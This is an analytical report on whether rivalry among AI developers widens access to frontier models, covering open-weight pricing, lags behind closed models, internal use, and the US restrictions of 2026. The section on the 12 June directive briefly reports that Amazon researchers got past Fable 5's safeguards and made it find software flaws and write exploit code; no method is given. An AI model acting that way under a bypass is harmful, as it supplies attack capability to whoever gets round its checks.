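In a statistical comparison of 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The discount ranged from 85% to 91%, depending on which other features they controlled for. Despite this discount, open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August but was back to a quarter by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programmers.

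The index probably misses something that customers care about, and customers probably also value open models less for other reasons, such as privacy worries, weaker support and unfamiliar names. Open models tend to look better on public tests than on private ones, so models with the same score may not be equally capable.

Use may have shifted since. CodeSOTA (2026), a website that tabulates AI data, estimated OpenRouter shares for the four weeks to mid-April 2026, using list prices to calculate spending. Six Chinese developers, several of which publish open weights, together had 52% of the tokens but only 22% of the spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 22% of the tokens and 70% of the spending. These figures suggest that cheap models accounted for much of the volume while expensive ones earned most of the money. They don't show the open-weight share, because some of the Chinese models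 were closed.

Savings from open-weight models are also smaller for the most capable ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a saving of 98%. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a saving of 60%.

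Open-weight models sell at a discount because a company that hosts one downloads it for free and has no training bill to recover. In the previous section's worked example, the host could charge close to the running cost of 20, because the developer had already paid the 300 for training and given the model away. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each in late 2025, so no host could charge much more than its rivals without offering something extra, such as speed. Prices for identical models still varied surprisingly widely. These low prices are very good for users, but they depend on someone being willing to pay for training and then give up most of the revenue, which competition among sellers doesn't guarantee.

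Anthropic's closed models, by contrast, cost nearly the same whether customers buy them from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to contracts that require it. If a single project let many companies resell its models but kept control of the resale price, as closed developers appear to do now, resellers might compete on service and convenience. Users would still see little of the price competition that makes resale attractive as a safeguard.

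### How much of this did rivalry cause?

No single organisation built all the frontier models from 2023 to 2026, so access under competition can't be compared directly with access under a single project. Some of the savings would clearly have occurred without competition. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. A single project buying the same chips would have had the same saving, though it might not have passed it on to users.

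Gundlach and colleagues make the best attempt to isolate competition's effect on prices. They assume that hosts already sell open-weight models at close to cost, because anyone with the right computers can enter that market. If so, the price of open models falls only as fast as the technology improves, and any faster fall in prices across all models must come from closed developers cutting their profit margins.

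On the science questions, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives competition a factor of about 1.2. Better hardware explains a factor of 1.4, and the rest goes to algorithms, broadly understood to include better training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs):

5.3 ≈ 1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.2 (competition)

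The same calculation for competition mathematics gives a much larger role to competition:

11.7 ≈ 1.4 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms) × 2.5 (competition)

Measured on a log scale, competition accounts for about a tenth of the first fall and a little over a third of the second. But these estimates are uncertain. For the science questions, the 90% intervals mostly overlap, at 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones, so shrinking profit margins might have contributed nothing.

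The method could also miss most of what competition does. If developers found better algorithms faster because they feared their rivals, the factor of 3 includes that effect, and a single project would have got less of it. The calculation also measures how fast margins shrank, which can't continue forever because no company can keep selling below cost. Over a decade, technology will therefore determine nearly all of the fall in price. A user choosing between the two arrangements would want to know how far above cost the price is at any moment, which depends on competition and can't be worked out from a rate of decline.

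Price cuts that follow a rival's release would be more direct evidence. Du tested for a date when the price trend changed and found the strongest break in May 2024. That month, DeepSeek entered the market with its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4. Du concludes that technology had been driving prices down until then, and that competition then drove them down faster.

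The test supports this less firmly than its reported p-value of 0.005 implies. Du tried many possible dates and reported the significance of the best one as if it were the only one tested, and only 16 of the prices date from before the break. GPT-4o can't have been a response to a model released the same month, although its price might have been. OpenAI's next launch, GPT-4o mini in July, looks more like a response, since its price of $0.15 was one cent above DeepSeek's.

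A clearer case came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with abilities similar to those of OpenAI's o1, at $0.55 per million input tokens. OpenAI charged $15 for o1, the first widely known model to reason at length before answering. Within a few months of o1's launch, people who could never have afforded that kind of model could use one for 96% less. Yet the price of reasoning models in Du's data was back up to $10 by the second quarter of 2025, so the most expensive models had come down by only a third. Du argues that the old premium must have reflected market power, since DeepSeek could not otherwise have charged so little. That assumes DeepSeek was covering its costs, which is likely but unproven.

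The R1 episode fits the way closed developers usually set prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in fewer than 1% of weeks and open models in over 10%. When a cheap rival appears, the leading developers tend to release a cheaper model rather than cut the price of an existing one. Users of mid-range models benefit quickly from this. Gundlach and colleagues noticed a sudden price drop among mid-range closed models, but no similar drop among open ones, and suspected that competition was the cause there too.

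R1 also makes it harder to judge how much competition among Western developers has widened access. DeepSeek is Chinese, so a single American project would have faced R1 too, though it might have reacted differently because it would have had fewer customers to lose.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

Open-weight models provide a minimum level of access, so their lag behind the frontier roughly limits how long most people wait for frontier capabilities. Estimates of this lag range from three to ten months, partly because the gap changes over time and partly because they use different definitions of "catching up".

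Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that open models lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model released so far and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the world's best model. Scores on the index are uncertain, so they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They used a generous threshold, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. If they had required its central score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months, according to Epoch AI. An earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap has grown slightly.

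Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models trail closed ones, because open-model developers seem to train more aggressively for well-known tests. In 2026 the best open models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. Private benchmarks can overstate it, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Even so, the lag for someone using an open model on unfamiliar work is probably nearer eight months than four.

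AISI and Epoch AI have separately measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released in 2025, so by its tests the lag was narrowing. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, published in October, uses a different index and a newer open model, GLM-5.3, so comparing it with AISI's results doesn't show that the gap widened again over the summer.

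No open model has yet matched the jump that AISI saw in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore shows how far behind the models users can download are, but not how long they will wait for an open model as good as today's best. These lags also leave out the time that a capability spends inside a company before release.

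### Users, countries and delayed releases

Two competing developers each report more than a billion users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, equivalent to about one in seven people worldwide, up from 100 million ChatGPT users in 2023. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The two totals can't be added together because they overlap and one is weekly while the other is monthly.

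A head count gives equal weight to someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe once a week and an engineer who runs agents all day. It also doesn't show how use is divided between rich and poor countries, or between paying and free users. AI could have a billion users while most of the world's poor had no access, or had only a weak free version. These totals suggest that competition hasn't stopped AI from reaching a vast public, but they don't show how evenly access is spread.

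Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have usually released their models in the EU and UK as soon as in the United States. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 of their releases between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the most likely reason for 56 of 68 delays and non-releases. The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly where companies wanted to train on personal data. GovAI attributed nine cases to other causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support.

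A count of delays overstates the harm to users, because a missing model matters less when a rival's equivalent is available. GovAI also checked access to the strongest model at the time. Users in Britain never had to wait for it, and users in the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the top-ranked model but its web app wasn't available there. European programmers could use Claude 3 Opus through the API from the first day.

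Delays also varied a lot by company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four. Europeans who couldn't get Meta's latest model could usually get something as good or better from another company. If Meta had been the only developer, about 26% of all releases would have been delayed or withheld in the EU. This is some of the best evidence that having several suppliers protects access, although a single developer that depended on European revenue might have worked harder than Meta did to satisfy European regulators.

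The dataset covers two wealthy markets with many paying customers, which companies have a strong incentive to serve. It has no data on how long people waited for access in countries where companies had less to gain.

Delays became rarer over the years, as companies built up their legal teams and regulators explained how the rules applied. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models had been in force for only ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed or withheld none of their publicly released models in either market. But several models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw a model that had been on general sale. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to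 European access than European regulation.

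## Would rival developers keep selling their strongest models?

The economic case for rivalry assumes that developers sell what they build. GovAI's count of European delays gives this some support, but it covers only models that companies released somewhere, not any they finished and kept secret. A company might keep a model secret because using it internally earns more than selling it would, because customers' use would help rivals copy it, or because the company lacks the computing power to serve customers. All of these reasons could apply to a single project too, so the comparison depends on whether rivalry makes them weaker or stronger.

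### Using computing power or selling it

A developer has a fixed number of chips at any moment, and chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. If the developer wants to make money, it should sell computing time when the price exceeds the value of the best internal use of that time. That value includes future profits from having a better model sooner, which are hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate.

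Suppose a developer's data centres draw 100 megawatts of electricity. The first megawatt used for research is worth $100 million a year, and each further megawatt is worth $1 million less, because the developer runs its best experiments first. If customers pay $40 million a year for what a megawatt can produce, the developer uses 60 megawatts for research and sells the output of the other 40. If better AI then makes every megawatt of research worth 50% more, research takes 73 megawatts and customers get 27. But if it also raises what customers will pay by 50%, to $60 million, the split returns to 60 and 40. More capable AI leaves less computing for customers only if its value to the developer's own researchers grows faster than its value to everybody else.

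Leading developers were near that split in the summer of 2026, according to Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that these developers used about 60% of their computing for research and development and 40% for customers. Anthropic kept adding capacity while its revenue growth slowed, which led him to think that developers had been moving computing away from customers for about three months. That evidence is suggestive, but weaker demand or lower prices would produce the same pattern.

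In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons why a developer wouldn't use all its computing for training. A company that did so would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy more computing the next year. Research also has diminishing returns. In Amodei's illustration, a company already spending $50 billion a year on research computing would make its model only slightly better by spending another $20 billion.

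Dylan Patel's figures show how strong this reason to sell can be. He put the basic cost of computing at $10–15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. At those rates, a megawatt that serves customers for a year can bring in enough to pay for another three to five, before salaries and other costs. A developer that used all its computing for its own research would do more research this year and much less the year after. Rivals that want to win the research race therefore need customers to fund their research, while a single project funded by taxpayers might not.

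Selling access to models pays for much less research when computing is expensive. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was charging $25–40 million per megawatt for ready-to-use computing capacity. At $40 million per megawatt, a developer that earns $50 million from each megawatt it uses to serve customers can pay for only 1.25 new megawatts with that revenue.

Shareholders may also resist a shift towards research. Dylan Patel imagined a company with 20 gigawatts of computing that could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt it sold to customers. Moving a tenth of that computing to research would mean giving up $200 billion a year. Patel still expected the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI to make such a shift, because they think building AGI will be worth more.

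### Which uses are worth keeping?

Developers have the clearest reason to keep a model private when it can help with AI research. The benefits compound, and the customers who would value that help most are competitors. In 2025, Acharya and Delaney asked why a company would give its rivals the tools that speed up its own work. They pointed to a coding assistant that Google had trained on its private code and let only its own engineers use. Financial trading gives developers a similar reason, because a forecast of a share price loses value as more people trade on it.

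In most other work, the customer has something that the developer lacks. A hospital has patients and a carmaker has factories, and a developer would usually earn more by selling to them than by trying to replace them. Even trading firms have so far been customers. Dylan Patel said that Jane Street, a trading firm that was among Anthropic's biggest customers, made far more from the AI it bought than Anthropic made from selling it. (Jane Street also sponsors the podcast.)

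The rule about computing time determines how much capacity customers get, but not which model runs on it, so a company could serve them last year's model and keep the newest one for itself. Suppose it has 40 megawatts for customers and the newest model would bring in $50 million per megawatt a year. If rivals have matched the old model, it brings in only $30 million per megawatt, and releasing the new one adds $800 million a year. If rivals are far behind, the old model might still bring in $45 million per megawatt, and releasing the new one would then add only $200 million.

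A developer with a long lead needs a much smaller benefit from secrecy to justify holding back its best model than one with a short lead. Forethought made the same point in the online discussion of its note. A company far ahead can sell weaker models at a large markup and use its best one to extend its lead. This applies to a single project almost by definition, and also to any of several competing developers that pulls well ahead.

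### Copying by rivals

Competitors can train their own models on a released model's outputs, a practice called distillation. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht attributes part of the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek, to distillation through largely unrestricted API access. He argues that leading developers can't tolerate this for long if they have only about six months to recover the cost of their research.

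Amodei gave an illustrative example of a model that cost $1 billion to train, then brought in $4 billion in a year and cost $1 billion to serve. At $250 million a month after serving costs, the developer would recover the training cost in four months. Open-weight models also trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If every customer left as soon as an equally good open model appeared, the developer would only just break even. Customers don't leave that quickly, but the $1 billion training figure also excludes most of the research behind the model.

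Fast copying discourages companies from training expensive models, but it can encourage them to sell models they have already trained. The training money is already spent, and if competitors will catch up in four months anyway, the developer should sell quickly while its model is still better than theirs. Copying is a reason to withhold a model only if withholding it slows the copying.

Stopping competitors from learning from a model is harder in a market with several sellers. If Anthropic closes its API, a competitor can learn from OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so Anthropic loses revenue and protects only what its own model does better. Developers have milder options, such as checking customers' identities or selling the model only inside their own products, and Leicht expects more of both. These measures keep the model on sale but worsen the terms for honest customers too.

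A single Western project could block distillation much more thoroughly than competing developers could. If it refused to sell access to its models, open-weight developers would lose some of the outputs they train on, and their free models could fall further behind. This would affect even people who had never used the project's models.

### The shortage of computing power

Leicht argues that comparing AI to ordinary software is misleading. Another copy of a program costs a software company almost nothing to supply, so the company has a reason to serve everyone who will pay even a little. Every request to a frontier model uses scarce computing power, so giving one customer access can reduce another's. Efficiency gains help mainly with older capabilities.

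*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus as one sign of the shortage. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns its direct competitor xAI, $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centres. SpaceX could have used those chips for xAI's models, but Anthropic offered more than they were worth to SpaceX internally. The agreement also shows that rivals will supply each other when the price is high enough.

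Shortages are likely to recur because developers have to order data centres a year or two before they know the demand. Amodei said a company that bought $1 trillion of computing a year and earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt. A cautious company orders less than it might need, and when demand is higher than expected, it has to raise prices, limit customers' use or take computing from its researchers.

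A shortage of computing power alone gives a company little reason to withhold its strongest model. If that model earns the most per megawatt, the company should sell it to whoever will pay most and drop its least profitable customers. Access would become less affordable, and free users and people on cheap subscriptions would be affected first.

It could also raise the price of open-weight models, because their hosts charge close to the cost of computing. Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would take 40–50% of the world's new AI computing in 2027, up from about 30% in 2026. He thought they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt if they wanted as much as 70% of it by 2028. At those prices, a host that now pays $12 million per megawatt would have to charge roughly two to four times as much for the same model on the same hardware, though better chips would offset some of the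 increase. A single project that bought chips on the same scale would have a similar effect, unless it used its buying power to hold prices down.

### Could every developer decide not to sell?

A commenter on the Forethought note proposed a simple model in which rivalry leads to no access. Setting up an API, customer support and a team to watch for misuse costs a developer $10 million. If it is the only seller, it earns $100 million. If two or more developers sell, competition drives prices down to the cost of serving customers, and each seller loses its $10 million. The commenter inferred that each developer would most like to be the only seller, but that all of them might prefer no sellers to several. They might all hold back from selling without an explicit agreement, and punish any developer that started.

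The preferences are right, but a situation in which nobody sells would still be unstable. Any one of the developers could then spend $10 million to start selling and earn $100 million, a gain of $90 million, while it would earn nothing by not selling.

Threatening to punish the first seller doesn't help much either. At worst, the others can enter the market and drive the price down, which ends the first seller's profits but doesn't take back what it has already earned. If the $100 million arrives evenly over a year, the first seller recovers its costs in about five weeks. To deter the first sale, the others would have to respond faster than that, and each would spend $10 million to enter a market with no profit left. The developers would therefore all withhold their models only if they had a binding agreement, or if withholding was worth more than $90 million to each of them.

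The model has stable outcomes in which exactly one developer sells and the rest stay out, because none of the others can profit by joining. Users then get access at a monopoly price even though several companies could supply them. If the developers can't coordinate on who sells, there is also an equilibrium in which each enters at random. With five developers, each must be indifferent between entering and staying out:

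100 × (chance that the other four stay out) = 10

The chance that all four others stay out is therefore 10%, so each developer stays out with probability 0.1^(1/4), or about 56%. All five stay out about 6% of the time (0.56⁵). Exactly one sells about 22% of the time. Two or more sell the remaining 72% of the time, which is very good for users and bad for the sellers.

Developers have more reason to sell if prices stay above running costs. With the quantity competition in the earlier worked example, five identical sellers would each earn a ninth of a monopolist's $100 million, or about $11 million. That just covers the $10 million cost of setting up, so all five would sell. They have still more reason to sell if their models differ. If each developer has customers worth $15 million who strongly prefer its model, selling earns it at least $5 million after setup costs whatever the others do,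 so no developer stays out in any equilibrium.

Amodei expects the AI industry to resemble cloud computing, where three or four companies earn moderate profits, though he thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the limited switching between developers' models on OpenRouter partly supports him.

The set-up cost in the model is also tiny compared with the real market. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that business customers spent $37 billion in 2025, with almost 90% of the market going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The commenter doubted that the silent outcome was realistic, partly because the first company to sell might keep its customers after others caught up, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. That doubt seems right, because developers would all stay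 silent only if each valued secrecy at billions of dollars a year, which is conceivable only if its internal model greatly speeds up AI research.

### How much do developers keep inside?

For years, developers have used their best models before outsiders could. Acharya and Delaney wrote in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025) that this lead lasted months for the most powerful systems. They expected the lead to grow as AI became more useful for research, and thought some important systems might never be released.

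A year later the gap was still a matter of months. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) puts internal models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Developers need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheap enough to serve, so these figures don't prove hoarding. The institute thinks the gap is probably widening, since developers now add a stage in which only selected partners get a model. It wants the government to have access to internal models, so it has some reason to emphasise them.

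The gap between the models developers use internally and those they sell could also widen if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Dylan Patel asked why Anthropic wouldn't then keep its internal models six months ahead of the ones it sold. Anthropic has reported that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average before 2025, with AI writing over 80% of it. Anthropic's internal models are clearly valuable to the company, although code output isn't the same as research progress.

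Developers sometimes sell a model but withhold some of its abilities. Anthropic reduced the AI research, hacking and biology abilities of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it sold to the public. Dylan Patel complained that customers couldn't use it to make their own AI systems run more efficiently. Anthropic may have limited AI research for safety reasons, but the limit also protects its business. Measures of access based on general benchmark scores would miss most of this, because the public model could score nearly as well as the internal one and still be much worse at the work that matters most to competitors.

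Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, has gone further and sold nothing, and it has never released a model. Its investors are paying for research in the hope of much larger returns later. This shows that not every rival has to sell, though a company without customers will find it hard to buy as much computing power as Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Windsurf and Cursor

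Developers have been more willing to refuse particular customers than to leave the market. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a company whose programming tool let users choose among several developers' models. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited limited computing power.

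Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf issued before Cognition bought the company, says that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice and that Windsurf had been willing to pay. Free users lost direct access to the Claude 3 models but could still use Claude with an access key from their own Anthropic account. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to offer a substitute. By 16 July, after the OpenAI deal had collapsed and Cognition had stepped in, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. That timing suggests that who owned Windsurf mattered more than the shortage of computing capacity.

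OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in August 2026. SpaceX had just bought the maker of Cursor, another popular programming tool, in a deal that Shah and Kalia (2026) of Reuters valued at $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the date, and said that Cursor would get no future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that the approaching release of its Astra model made this more important.

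OpenAI's distrust may well be sincere, but its withdrawal from Cursor also helped its own programming tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says OpenAI used access to its models as a way to compete. IDC adds that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys.

Neither decision stopped the public from using the models. The tools that lost access were controlled by a competitor, and their users could go to the developer directly or switch to another model. But the decisions worsened the terms for companies building on the models. A start-up that relies on someone else's model now has to worry about who might acquire it and whether its supplier will launch a competing product. Brookings points out that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products without its approval, while Google's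 and OpenAI's forbid them to develop competing models.

Rivalry caused these refusals and also limited the harm they did. A single project would have no competitor to weaken by withholding its models, although it might still favour its own applications. If it did cut a company off, that company could not switch to another developer's model, as it can now switch from Claude to Gemini. Brookings thinks refusals may fail today because customers can switch, but warns that three dominant suppliers might all refuse the same customer, leaving it with Chinese open-weight models.

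### Forecasts of withheld models

In May 2026 Leicht forecast that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". He expected distillation, scarce computing, security worries and the US government to reinforce one another. A new model would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies that could use it for defence, and then to firms that had passed strict checks. Everybody else would get it months later, mostly through chatbots and coding tools with limits on use. By the time ordinary customers had something like full access, the next model would already be going through the same stages. To ease the computing shortage, Leicht recommends building more data centres, including in allied countries that offer cheap energy in exchange for guaranteed access.

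Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that commercial pressure alone could lead developers to withhold their newest models. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are tied, prices will fall and profits will come from products built on the models. A company with a narrow lead might then do best by keeping its newest model private and using it to build software that competitors can't match.

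This is plausible for a few products, but a narrow lead doesn't last long. A company would have to build something valuable and win loyal customers before a rival offered the same capability to everyone. Meanwhile it would lose most of its API revenue, as Big Technology acknowledges. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview the same week, saying of advanced AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands", though that isn't a binding promise. Even if OpenAI did withhold the model, people could still use its abilities through OpenAI's products, so the main losers would be programmers and start-ups that wanted to build their own products with it.

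Developers have so far kept releasing new models every few weeks. But FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, mentions that OpenAI was already advertising the strength of an internal model that had been in training since 28 August. Frequent releases show that the models on sale are improving quickly, but developers could still always have a stronger model that they haven't released. For most everyday uses, these releases are evidence against Leicht's forecast, though six months is a short time to test a prediction about long-term trends.

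OpenAI's Astra shows that a developer with close rivals can lose revenue by waiting to release a model. During the summer OpenAI had not released Astra, and Dylan Patel said that even OpenAI's own staff didn't have wide access. By November customers could use GPT-6 Astra, but it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Had OpenAI kept Astra private until then, it would have lost the chance to charge for the best model on the market. A single Western project holding back a model that strong would have faced competition only from Chinese developers, most of which were still months behind.

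## What happened when the strongest models were restricted in 2026?

Commercial incentives can lead developers to either widen or restrict access, but the restrictions of 2026 began with security concerns. In April Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and declined to sell it to the public. By the end of June a US government order had taken two of the company's newer models offline, and officials were reportedly approving customers for one of OpenAI's models. Developers were competing hard throughout, so these months are a good test of whether competition protects access when someone has a serious reason to restrict it.

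### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its competitor Google, and extended access to over 40 other organisations. The company was worried by the model's ability to find such flaws. For example, the model had found a way to crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. Members shared up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

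That spring the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 more organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with officials and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect over 100 million people, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most a thousandth of that number.

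OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and then offered a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure, as it announced on 7 May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Individuals, companies and governments can apply for trusted access through Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. A programmer with no interest in hacking lost little under this approach, but went without Mythos's general coding ability because Anthropic withheld the entire model.

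Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 9 June, when it released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic put Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, on general sale, and routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public thus got general abilities at Mythos's level 63 days after the April announcement of Mythos Preview. Many Glasswing partners had a longer head start, since they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before it was announced.

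### The directive of 12 June

By then the government was building its own review process. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, in which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, calls this a "preview before the preview", because officials would see a model before the developer's trusted partners did.

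Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would switch both models off for everyone. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

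The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them succeeded.

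Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the government's action had a factual basis (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). If they were right, the directive denied a very large number of people access to a model while withholding almost nothing from attackers.

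On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back five days before Fable 5, the safer version offered to the public. This order makes some sense if officials mainly wanted to know who the users were, but it also means that a mass-market product can be at a disadvantage in a security review even when it is less dangerous.

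Fable 5 was also slightly worse to use when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Until 7 July, subscribers on the main paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to use credits.

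### The government's list

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. Accounts differ on how involved the government was in choosing them. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving customers one by one. Quartz described a "government-curated access list" that went beyond the June order, which had asked only for a chance to check models before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. By 9 July the government had approved a wider launch, so most customers waited about two weeks.

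OpenAI didn't think Sol crossed the company's risk threshold. It defended a phased release as a precaution, but said this kind of government process keeps the best tools from users and so shouldn't become the long-term default.

A week later the list seemed to have become a general policy. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval. The denial and the reports could both be accurate, because officials might leave the release to the company but still object to names on its list. After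 what happened to Anthropic, a company would probably take such an objection seriously.

The White House finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. This matters a great deal for access, because reviewing each open-weight model could have delayed even the minimum level of AI available to everyone.

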